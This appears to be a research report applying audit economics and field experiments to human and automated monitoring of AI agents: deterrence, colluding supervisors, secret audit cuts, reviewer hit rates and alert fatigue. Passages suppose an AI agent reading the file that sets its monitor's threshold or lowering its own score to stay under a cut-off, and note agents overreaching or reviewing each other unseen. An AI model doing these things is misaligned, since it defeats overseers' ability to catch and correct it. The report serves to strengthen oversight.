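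When setting its yearly audit budget, a company that audits AI agents couldn't tell from its records whether a year without findings meant that the audits had deterred all misbehavior or that they had accomplished nothing. The staff Carlucci and colleagues describe, who delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, face the same problem.

There is also some empirical evidence of this danger. *The Effect of Tax and Audit Rates on Compliance* (1987) found that the decline in US auditing between 1977 and 1985 more than accounted for the estimated rise in individual noncompliance. The finding comes from a model fitted to national figures, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

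### Giving the budget to someone else

*Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) offers a way to make the promise believable. In its model, a government wants the best outcome for its citizens but can commit only to overall figures about its auditing, because outsiders can't verify how it divides the audit budget among returns. Taxpayers know that the government can rearrange the audits within any promised total once the returns are in.

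The government can solve the problem by giving a manager authority over audits and a simple pay scheme based on the same overall figures. With the right scheme, the result is as good as if the government could commit to every detail. Melumad and Mookherjee also show that the result is worse if the government keeps the authority and promises those figures directly. The public can verify the same amount in both cases, but the manager isn't trying to do what is best for society after the returns come in and so isn't tempted in the same way.

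In the example with stakes of 1 and 9, the company saves 1 whenever it skips an audit of an obedient inspectee, but a manager with a protected budget and a bonus for completing the announced number of audits saves nothing by skipping one. That bonus alone would reward quick looks at trivial actions, so the company would also need to pay for quality. Planted attacks would let it reward quality even in a year with no real violations.

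If leadership can quietly rewrite the manager's bonus or take back the money, it faces the original temptation again. For delegation to deter the inspectee, the inspectee must also know that the manager exists and how the bonus works. *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, by Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, finds that delegation at best equals central control when a contract can cover every contingency. That is probably a minor objection here, since no contract is likely to specify in advance which of 100,000 weekly actions deserve a person's attention.

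### When the supervisor sides with the supervised

A manager with authority over audits can also make private arrangements with the people being audited. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three levels: a principal who wants the work done well, an agent who does it (here a worker, not an AI), and a supervisor who sees more of the work than the principal does. In the paper's running example, the supervisor samples the pieces a worker makes and reports how many are faulty.

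If the principal can see every payment between the worker and the supervisor, a fixed salary is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because lying brings no benefit. The principal can then tie the worker's pay to the supervisor's reports. This fails when payments can be hidden, because the worker loses money with each reported fault, the supervisor loses nothing by hiding one, and any small favour makes silence worthwhile for both. Raising the supervisor's reward for reporting faults doesn't help in this example, since the two will choose whichever report brings them the most in total and split the proceeds. The principal would do as well without a supervisor.

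The favours are seldom cash. Tirole's examples include workers who keep the peace on a foreman's shop floor and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. Long acquaintance makes such bargains easier to keep, which is one reason to rotate supervisors or bring in outside auditors. He also notes that the extreme result depends on the principal having no other evidence. A principal who can observe an outcome related to the work's true quality can make the supervisor useful by tying the supervisor's pay to that outcome.

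In Tirole's model, the supervisor inspects and then lies about the result. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a bargain made before any inspection, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. Raising a monitor's alert threshold or cutting its audits is closer to this second kind of collusion, because it leaves less to report and so the person who does it never has to falsify a report.

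One remedy is to give supervisors something to lose. In the tax model of *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989), the government lets licensed auditors earn unusually high profits and threatens to revoke the licence of any auditor it catches helping a tax evader. This keeps taxpayers honest at a low audit rate, but it works only if the government has its own way to catch the auditors.

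Suppose a monitor serves two principals, the AI company that runs it and a bank that uses the company's agents. Tirole's model has only one principal, but his account of who colludes with whom still applies. He expects a supervisor to side with the party that it deals with longest and that knows what it has seen, because that party can tell whether the supervisor is keeping a bargain. For the staff who run the monitor, that party is the AI company, which also pays their salaries, so a bargain may not be needed. The bank receives reports that are true but incomplete. It can't tell whether a month with few alerts had little suspicious activity or a high threshold unless it has its own evidence, such as results from attacks it planted without telling the company.

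### Who knows about a cut

The harm from an audit cut depends on who learns of it. Suppose a company states that it catches 12% of harmful actions, then cuts its audits so that it catches only 8%. The monitored party has stakes of 1 and 9 and believed the 12% figure. A second principal, such as the bank, uses the same figure as its safety estimate.

| Who knows about the cut | Violations per 100 opportunities | Violations caught | Second principal's estimate |
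|---|---|---|---|
| No cut made | 0 | 0 | 12%, correct |
| Everyone | 100 | 8 | Revised to 8%, correct |
| The company alone | 0 | 0 | 12%, too high |
| The company and the monitored party | 100 | 8 | 12%, too high |

When everyone knows about the change, deterrence fails, but the bank can at least correct its estimate and object. It would also have to revise its forecast of violations. A careless reader of the company's figures could take the rise in catches from none to eight as proof that the monitor has improved.

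A cut that the monitored party doesn't see leaves deterrence intact, because the party's behaviour depends on the rate it believes in. This makes secret cuts tempting. The party would be slow to discover the change by experiment. Ten violations in a row would go uncaught 43% of the time at the new rate and 28% at the old one, so even ten successes are weak evidence of a cut. But an AI agent that works on the company's own code might read the file that sets the threshold. And if the monitored party expects companies to make such cuts, it won't have believed the 12% in the first place. A secret cut also makes the bank's estimate wrong unless the company tells the bank in confidence, which would correct the estimate without weakening deterrence.

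The worst case is a cut that the monitored party knows about but the other principal doesn't. The monitored party knows it now gains from violations, detection has fallen, and the bank still believes that the company catches 12% of harmful actions and that this is enough to prevent them. If the company doesn't disclose the eight harmful actions it catches, the bank sees a clean record and takes it as confirmation. This may also be the easiest kind of secret to keep by accident. A monitored engineering team works in the same building as the people who change the settings, so it will hear about a new threshold long before any customer does.

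### Parties that penalties do not reach

All these results assume an inspectee who weighs a gain against a penalty, but an agent that deletes a database by mistake makes no such calculation. If 100 such mistakes reach a company's systems, cutting the audit rate from 12% to 8% reduces the number caught from 12 to eight, whether or not the cut is secret. McCubbin reports an argument by the economist Louis Kaplow that when people underreport their tax by accident, high fines add little deterrence, and it may be better to lower them and spend more on detection.

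Deliberate harm by an AI model is a harder case. A company can penalize a model by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off, but nobody knows how much a given model would count these as losses, or whether it would do so consistently. By the formula d/(b + d), if the loss is only as large as the gain, the company must catch half of all attempts in order to deter them, and if the loss is zero it must catch every one. It must also catch nearly every attempt by a model that expects one success to put it beyond punishment. Against such models the company can rely only on detection, not deterrence, and a threshold of 3.28 that would deter a careful engineer with 50 flags a week would miss 90% of what they did.

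The theory fits engineers and managers better, because they have jobs to lose. Even for people, though, its predictions are less clear-cut than the 10% dividing line suggests. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) reviewed theories of how an audit changes a taxpayer's later behaviour, apart from changing how likely another audit seems. Some taxpayers may try to win back what the audit cost them, and others may learn how little the auditors can find. An audit can make the same person more or less honest, depending on the assumptions.

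## Field experiments that changed audit rates or the auditor's paymaster

Ordinary audit records don't reliably show what audits achieve. Inspectors go where they expect trouble, so frequently audited factories and taxpayers look worse than the rest, even if the audits improve their behaviour. Economists have therefore randomly assigned some of them to more scrutiny, or to a different kind of auditor, and compared the groups afterwards.

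### From a 4% chance of an audit to certainty

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. The local project team could steal some of it by billing for materials that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken selected 283 of the villages at random, by subdistrict. Officials there learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

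To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road, estimated how much material it contained and asked local suppliers what that would cost. Workers told them what the project had paid in wages. Olken compared the total with the village's reported spending. On average, 27.7% of the money was missing in villages with the usual audit odds and 19.2% in villages that were certain of an audit.

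That drop of 8.5 percentage points is about 30% of the original level, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 17 points, and one analysis gives a drop of only 4.8 points. When related works such as culverts are included, every analysis gives a drop of about nine points.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused the whole effect. The final audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring, and villages that also had an audit during construction did no better than the others. This fits deterrence theory. But the theory also implies that an audit that is certain to happen should stop anyone with something to lose, and almost a fifth of the money still disappeared.

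Part of that fifth may be measurement error, because the level depends on how much sand and rock goes missing in honest construction, which Olken estimated by building four test roads. A more important reason is probably that audits seldom led to punishment. The auditors found fault in 90% of the villages, but mostly with paperwork, such as missing receipts or purchases without proper bids. They almost never had enough evidence for a prosecution. In the catch formula, the audit share was 100%, but the reviewer hit rate was close to zero if a hit requires proof of theft. Officials with more to lose responded more strongly, and Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

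Some officials may have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. On average, 30% of all households got such work. Alternatively, officials nervous about the audit might have wanted workers they could trust. Olken leans towards favouritism but considers the evidence only suggestive.

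Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468, so the programme paid for itself on that simple comparison. A smaller programme might have been better value, but the experiment tested only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so it doesn't show where between them officials changed their behaviour. If a 25% chance of an audit would have been enough for most officials, the government could later have cut the rate to 25% with little harm, but if most needed near certainty, the same cut would have undone most of the gain.

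### When the auditor depends on the audited party

In another part of the experiment, Olken gave villagers anonymous comment forms about the road project. In some villages, neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government handed out the forms, and missing spending didn't fall. In others, schools sent them home with pupils, and missing spending fell by five to nine points, though some of these estimates are not statistically significant. The heads' forms came back about 10% more favourable, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had probably given them to their supporters.

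Professional auditors can have a similar conflict of interest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied one in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Highly polluting plants there must have an outside firm measure their emissions in three seasons each year, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

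Independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. At plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A figure just under the limit avoids a penalty and looks less suspicious than a very low one. Below-threshold testing would probably have exposed the false readings quickly, because they were concentrated in the range it checks.

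The trial covered 473 plants and changed the rules for about half of them. In that half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Engineers re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. Auditors knew the odds of a check in advance, as game theorists recommend.

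Under the old rules, auditors reported readings as within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. Under the new rules, the gap shrank to about five points. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Part of this difference comes from a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues have evidence that those extreme readings were genuine. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

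The regulator's penalties are a likely explanation. It threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore mattered most to plants far above the limit. An AI company could create a similar gap between its official threshold and its real one by flagging many actions but following up on only the most blatant.

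The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it doesn't show that changing the paymaster is enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor known to be lenient will get more work if plants can still choose, even with some checks. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. But it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so this evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison. A company that let an outside body pay its auditors but added no repeat checks would be trying something the trial did not test.

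### Where extra audits go

Plants under the new rules had no more regular audits than the others. At the same time, the same economists, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested the effect of more inspections by the regulator's own staff. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, with the extra visits assigned at random, raised compliance only slightly.

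They suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, half get fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. The extra visits were assigned at random, so many went to plants that the regulator had seen little reason to inspect. Given how the regulator used its penalties, a visit that found a modest violation was unlikely to cost the plant much.

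Duflo and colleagues used the trial to fit a model of how the regulator and the plants behave. In simulations, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. At that ratio, doubling the number of inspections by adding random ones would increase the reduction in pollution by about a third, or by less if some visits duplicated what the regulator already knew. The ratio depends on the model's assumptions, since the trial didn't directly compare chosen and random inspections.

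In the worked example of an AI monitor, too, 200 weekly audits caught nearly three times as many harmful actions when people audited the highest-scoring flags as when they chose flags at random. A company that publishes only the number of audits would report 200 in both cases. It could keep that number constant while its selection got worse, or drop the least useful audits and still catch almost as many harmful actions.

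Good targeting requires good information. The Gujarat regulator chose its targets much better than chance, but its information was poor. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better pollution monitoring would reduce emissions.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* found that random inspections by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, reduced serious injuries and illnesses at the inspected workplaces by an average of 9% over the next five years. It estimates that sending inspectors where they would prevent the most harm could avert 66% more injuries at the inspected sites for the same money. This estimate, like the Gujarat model's, comes from a simulation, and in both the choice of site matters a great deal.

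Audits are least useful where another record already makes cheating difficult. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) followed more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. An earlier version of the paper puts evasion at 0.3% for income that third parties, such as employers, report to the authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report 95% of all income. These figures imply that people evaded tax on about 2% of all income, and that nearly nine tenths of that evasion was in the 5% that only they reported.

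An auditor who picked Danish income at random would therefore find very little evasion. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes this mainly to third-party reporting, which makes cheating difficult, rather than to moral reluctance, so the low rate doesn't show that Danes were unusually honest and needed no checks. Similarly, a company that finds few harmful actions in its AI agents' well-recorded work should not assume that the agents behave as well where the only record is their own account.

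The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves. The letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, and Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher audit probability. Olken's experiment could not provide this evidence on differences in the audit rate because it tested only two extremes. However, the letters varied the stated probability of an audit, not the number of audits that took place.

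More audits had a large effect in Java but little effect in Gujarat, and the circumstances help explain why. In Java, the chance of an audit rose 25-fold, the villages knew about it in advance, and each project offered an opportunity to steal. In Gujarat, inspections only doubled, and the regulator was already visiting the plants it thought were worst. A company with very few audits and no independent records is in a situation closer to Java's. If a company already audits its highest-scoring flags and its scores are reliable, its situation is closer to Gujarat's, and it would probably gain more from better scores or firmer follow-up than from extra random audits.

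### What the trials leave open about AI systems

None of these trials involved an AI system, and none reduced scrutiny. A cut might not simply reverse the effect of an increase. The researchers in Java and Denmark also told people about the audits they might face, so those results are weak evidence about the effects of a secret cut. None of the trials changed an alert threshold either, and the legal pollution limit in Gujarat stayed the same throughout.

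The results on deterrence are the hardest to apply to AI models. The fall in missing money in Java came from officials who had elections and reputations to worry about, and it appeared before the final audits. An AI model that ignores the threat of an audit would produce no such benefit. The trial also didn't measure how much stolen money an audit would recover from people who ignored the threat.

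The evidence on auditors is more relevant, because people audit AI agents too. But the auditors in Gujarat were private firms that competed for clients, while an AI company's own reviewers are employees who don't lose a client when they report a problem. Reviewers may have other reasons to dismiss a flag, such as a long queue or colleagues who want to release a product, and random assignment might not change those much. An outside evaluator that needs the company's permission to see its records is more like the Gujarat auditors.

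Repeating these experiments with AI agents would also be difficult, because harmful actions are probably rare. In Java, about a quarter of the money was missing on average, so a few hundred villages were enough to detect a fall of 30%. Suppose one AI action in 10,000 is harmful, and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 1.5 million independent actions in each group, and someone would have to judge every one correctly. A trial with planted attacks could be smaller, but it would measure only how many attacks the auditors catch. It couldn't measure whether more audits make an agent less likely to attempt harm, because the testers decide when a planted attack happens.

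## How much human reviewers catch

The worked example assumed that auditors never misjudge what they read. Real auditors do, and their hit rate depends partly on how much time the company gives them. A team's nominal capacity is the number of cases it can mark as reviewed in a given period, while its effective capacity is the number it can judge with a known hit rate. Telling auditors to hurry can quickly raise nominal capacity but may not raise effective capacity.

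Suppose a team has 300 reviewer-hours a week and a proper audit takes 20 minutes, so it can do 900 audits. The monitor flags 3,000 actions that week. If reviewers pick 900 of them at random and recognise 70% of the harmful actions they audit, they catch 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of the flagged harmful actions. If someone then closes the other 2,100 flags in bulk, the dashboard will show all 3,000 as closed, even though reviewers audited only 900.

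The reviewers could instead spend six minutes on every flag. This would catch more than the 900 proper audits only if the hit rate at six minutes is above 21%. Six minutes may be enough to spot an agent deleting a database, but not to find a subtle flaw in code that takes ten minutes to follow. A company can't tell from its dashboard which plan is better, so it would need to measure the hit rate at both speeds.

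### Why backlogs grow suddenly

A team with enough hours on average will still have a queue, because flags arrive unevenly and some audits take longer than others. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer, flags that arrive at random, and audit times that vary widely around an average. If the reviewer is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average audit length. With 20-minute audits, that is 80 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, three hours at 90%, over six hours at 95% and 33 working hours at 99%. Larger teams have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply as reviewers get closer to being busy all the time.

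A small cut in audit capacity can make flags wait much longer for review. A team that can audit 900 flags a week and receives 800 has room for 100 more. If the company cuts its capacity by 10%, to 810, the team can still in principle audit every flag it receives, but it has room for only ten more, and the average wait grows more than tenfold.

When a monitor raises more flags than staff can audit, the backlog keeps growing. With 3,000 flags and 900 audits a week, it reaches 8,400 flags after four weeks, which is more than nine weeks' work. The staff then have to audit faster, close old flags unread or ask for a higher threshold. Of these changes, only the higher threshold shows up in the monitor's settings.

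Switching to a new model can also overload a review team. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A company that switched from the second system to the first would need about a third more review, and it couldn't predict this from the accuracy figures.

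### Rare targets and long watches

At the lower threshold in the worked example, about one flag in 270 was correct. People are bad at finding things that rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors had volunteers search for targets in a simulated baggage check. When the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they become rare, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts.

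People miss rare targets partly because those who rarely find anything get quicker at deciding that nothing is there, and partly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

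The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. That remedy also made people raise more false alarms.

A hit rate measured on a test set full of attacks will therefore probably be higher than the rate in real work. If reviewers recognised 90% of attacks when half the cases were attacks, and their misses rose fourfold in real work, they would catch only 60%. Raising the alert threshold should help only a little. Even at the higher threshold in the worked example, one flag in 74 (about 1.4%) was correct, which is close to the 1% prevalence at which Wolfe's volunteers did so badly.

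How long someone has been watching also matters. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why air force operators were missing German submarines on their radar. Mackworth later had people watch a clock hand for rare irregular movements and found that they noticed fewer as the session went on, a decline called the vigilance decrement.

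*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on why people detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch. One explanation is that tired observers become worse at telling targets from everything else, which would lower a reviewer's ROC curve. Another is that they start to demand stronger evidence before they report anything, which would move the reviewer along the curve, like raising an alert threshold during the shift. Rest might restore a reviewer's judgement, but a reviewer who has grown reluctant to report anything may need feedback on missed cases.

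Unlike radar operators, auditors of AI agents work from a written record that doesn't vanish, so they can stop, reread and come back later. The vigilance results therefore probably overstate how much a careful auditor's performance declines over a day, but they apply better to someone clearing hundreds of short alerts to meet a target.

### Trials of people checking AI

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested more directly how much human reviewers catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 such defects with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the faulty code at four or five out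 of five.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The defect itself mattered even more than skill, with success rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single hit rate for a team leaves out much of the variation.

Participants also improved, from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. There is some evidence that alertness fades fast. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed between the two groups.

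These participants were mostly intermediate programmers working on their own tasks, so a professional auditor reviewing a flagged action would presumably do better. But two thirds of their tasks contained a defect, whereas an auditor who rarely sees a harmful action would have much less reason to stay alert.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

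Yan's experiment also gives some evidence on whether fewer false alarms make people more careful. For a second group, an AI model approved eight of the harmless actions itself and sent the remaining ten actions, including all seven oversteps, to the user. These users still approved 46% of the oversteps. A session of a few minutes is too short to cause alert fatigue, so filtering might help over weeks of use. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since a user might want the $12 travel insurance even though nobody had asked for it.

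Better displays may save time without improving judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that people read when they check an agent's work. In a test with 12 people, they found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. If this held up in a larger trial, reviewers could check more work in the same time with the same accuracy. The added confidence is a problem, because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong verdict won't ask for a second opinion.

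Auditors often start from another machine's assessment, such as a suspicion score or a summary of the flag. Doctors who start from an AI's suggestion are prone to automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of automated output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors chose the right diagnosis 76% of the time, against 91% for the others, despite 20 hours of training in using such tools critically. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably lowered accuracy among the doctors who read them by more than the difference in averages.

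Warnings can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colour-coded accuracy rating for each recommendation, produced by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. Experts may need less help. In another trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses, and cardiologists who oversaw the system usually noticed them. However, they often described these fabrications as mild, and the system was not trying to hide them.

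### Sign-off without review

Reporting on the health insurer Cigna shows that a required human review can become a formality. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna system called PXDX checked the tests and treatments in each claim against a list of those accepted for the diagnosis and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

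Internal records showed over 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is 100 hours of work in total, compared with 100,000 hours if each case had taken 20 minutes. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. Each month Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would seldom learn that a denial was wrong.

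Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that no one was denied care, since the reviews came after treatment. Members later sued Cigna in California over the system, The Hospitalist reported.

According to the records, a doctor had decided every one of those claims. A company that audits AI agents could end up with similar records, though its reviewers would be clearing flags rather than refusing payments. Work marked "reviewed" may not even have been reviewed by a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular software projects. Other agents were the only recorded reviewers of 7,625 changes, and people were the only recorded reviewers of 1,316.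 Some maintainers may have read changes without leaving a comment.

### A cut that did no harm

Swedish breast screening provides the best evidence that a service can cut human review safely. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave a score from 1 to 10 to each scan from a randomly chosen half of the women. Scans that scored 10 still had two readers, and the rest had one. The radiologists saw the score, and the system also marked the places that looked abnormal on the more suspicious scans.

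*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support did 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 done without it. They found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, with no significant increase in false positives.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years, are a better test. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence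 interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial set out to show that interval cancers would rise by no more than 20%, and it narrowly did, but it didn't show that they fell. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without.

The trial dropped second readings on low-scoring scans, which contained few of the cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found that 92% of the scans in the AI group scored 9 or below and contained only 36 of the 244 cancers detected. Every scan still had at least one human reader, whereas in most AI monitoring the threshold determines whether anyone looks at all. MASAI therefore supports dropping second opinions on low-scoring cases much more than it supports leaving flags unread. The radiologists also gained a tool that marked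 suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the benefit of those marks from the effect of fewer readings.

The researchers settled in advance on one version of the AI system, a written rule for who read which scans, and a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to three cancers per 1,000. They also tracked the share of women called back for more tests, since a drop could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

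They could also eventually learn the truth. Biopsies settled the suspicious cases, and a cancer that screening missed would usually become apparent within a couple of years. An AI company has no registry of harmful actions that its reviewers cleared. Some would be discovered through an outage or a theft, but a well-hidden flaw in the code might not be.

Tumours also don't change their appearance to score 9 instead of 10, whereas an AI agent that knew the cut-off might change its behaviour to stay below it. Because tumours can't adapt in this way, Lång and colleagues could safely use the prevalence effect deliberately. They expected radiologists who knew that a scan was high-risk to look harder, and those who knew it was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms. If an agent could lower its own score, reviewers who knew the score would relax when they needed to look harder. Even without an adversary,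 Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI.

The result also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography system on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. This improvement also changed which scans the rule "two readers for a score of 10" would select.

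### Measuring effective capacity

The most direct method is to plant realistic attacks in the queue and count how many the reviewers recognise. About 80 are enough to measure a hit rate of 70% to within ten percentage points. Planting ten a week takes eight weeks and uses about 1% of the 900 audits. If the reviewers recognised 56 of the 80, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate would run from 59% to 79%. The team in the opening example could then say that it catches between 18% and 24% of flagged harmful actions, provided the planted attacks are about as hard to spot as real ones.

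Planting cases may also make reviewers more alert, because it makes harmful actions more common. In the worked example, 900 random flags would contain three or four harmful actions, so planting ten more would roughly quadruple the number of targets. Any extra alertness would help while the planting continued, but the measured hit rate wouldn't hold if the company stopped. Planting also may not improve detection much. In the experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each case.

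Second readings can estimate a reviewer's hit rate on real cases, provided the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's verdicts. The estimate is the share of the second reviewer's finds that the first also found. If the second finds 20 harmful actions and the first had found 14 of them, the estimate is 70%. It will be too high if both tend to miss the same difficult cases. The readings in MASAI weren't independent, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment.

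The drawback of second readings is the time they take. Harmful actions are so rare among the flags that to find 20, the team would have to read each week's 900 audited cases twice for about nine weeks. Within its 300 hours, it could audit only 450 flags a week this way. Two independent reviewers with hit rates of 70% would together recognise 91% of the harmful actions they read, but the team would catch only 14% of those flagged, down from 21%. An overloaded team should therefore reserve second readings for a small sample.

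Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, since the reviewing software can record it automatically. A time as short as 1.2 seconds proves that a review was inadequate. Reviewers may leave a case open while doing something else, however, so a long time doesn't prove that the review was good. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairs, so the gap overstates the benefit of reading more slowly.

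Counting keystrokes and clicks would be a worse guide. In the same study, people who caught a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, possibly because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it. A company that scored reviewers on visible activity could reward the ones who missed more.

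## What AI companies have disclosed about their monitors and reviewers

An outsider would need all four rates in the catch formula, for the same system at the same time, to work out how much a company's monitoring catches. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more of these figures than any other developers, but neither appears to have published a reviewer hit rate for its agent monitoring. Many of the other figures describe only the first stage of a multi-stage pipeline.

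### Twenty transcripts a week

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a monitor that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least 10% of the coding agent's edits and commands, and each time it also looked at the other actions in the session. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic describes its monitoring as covering a large majority of internal Claude Code use. Both descriptions can be correct, because if each action in a session of 30 had an independent 10% chance of selection, the monitor would run at least once in 96% of such sessions.

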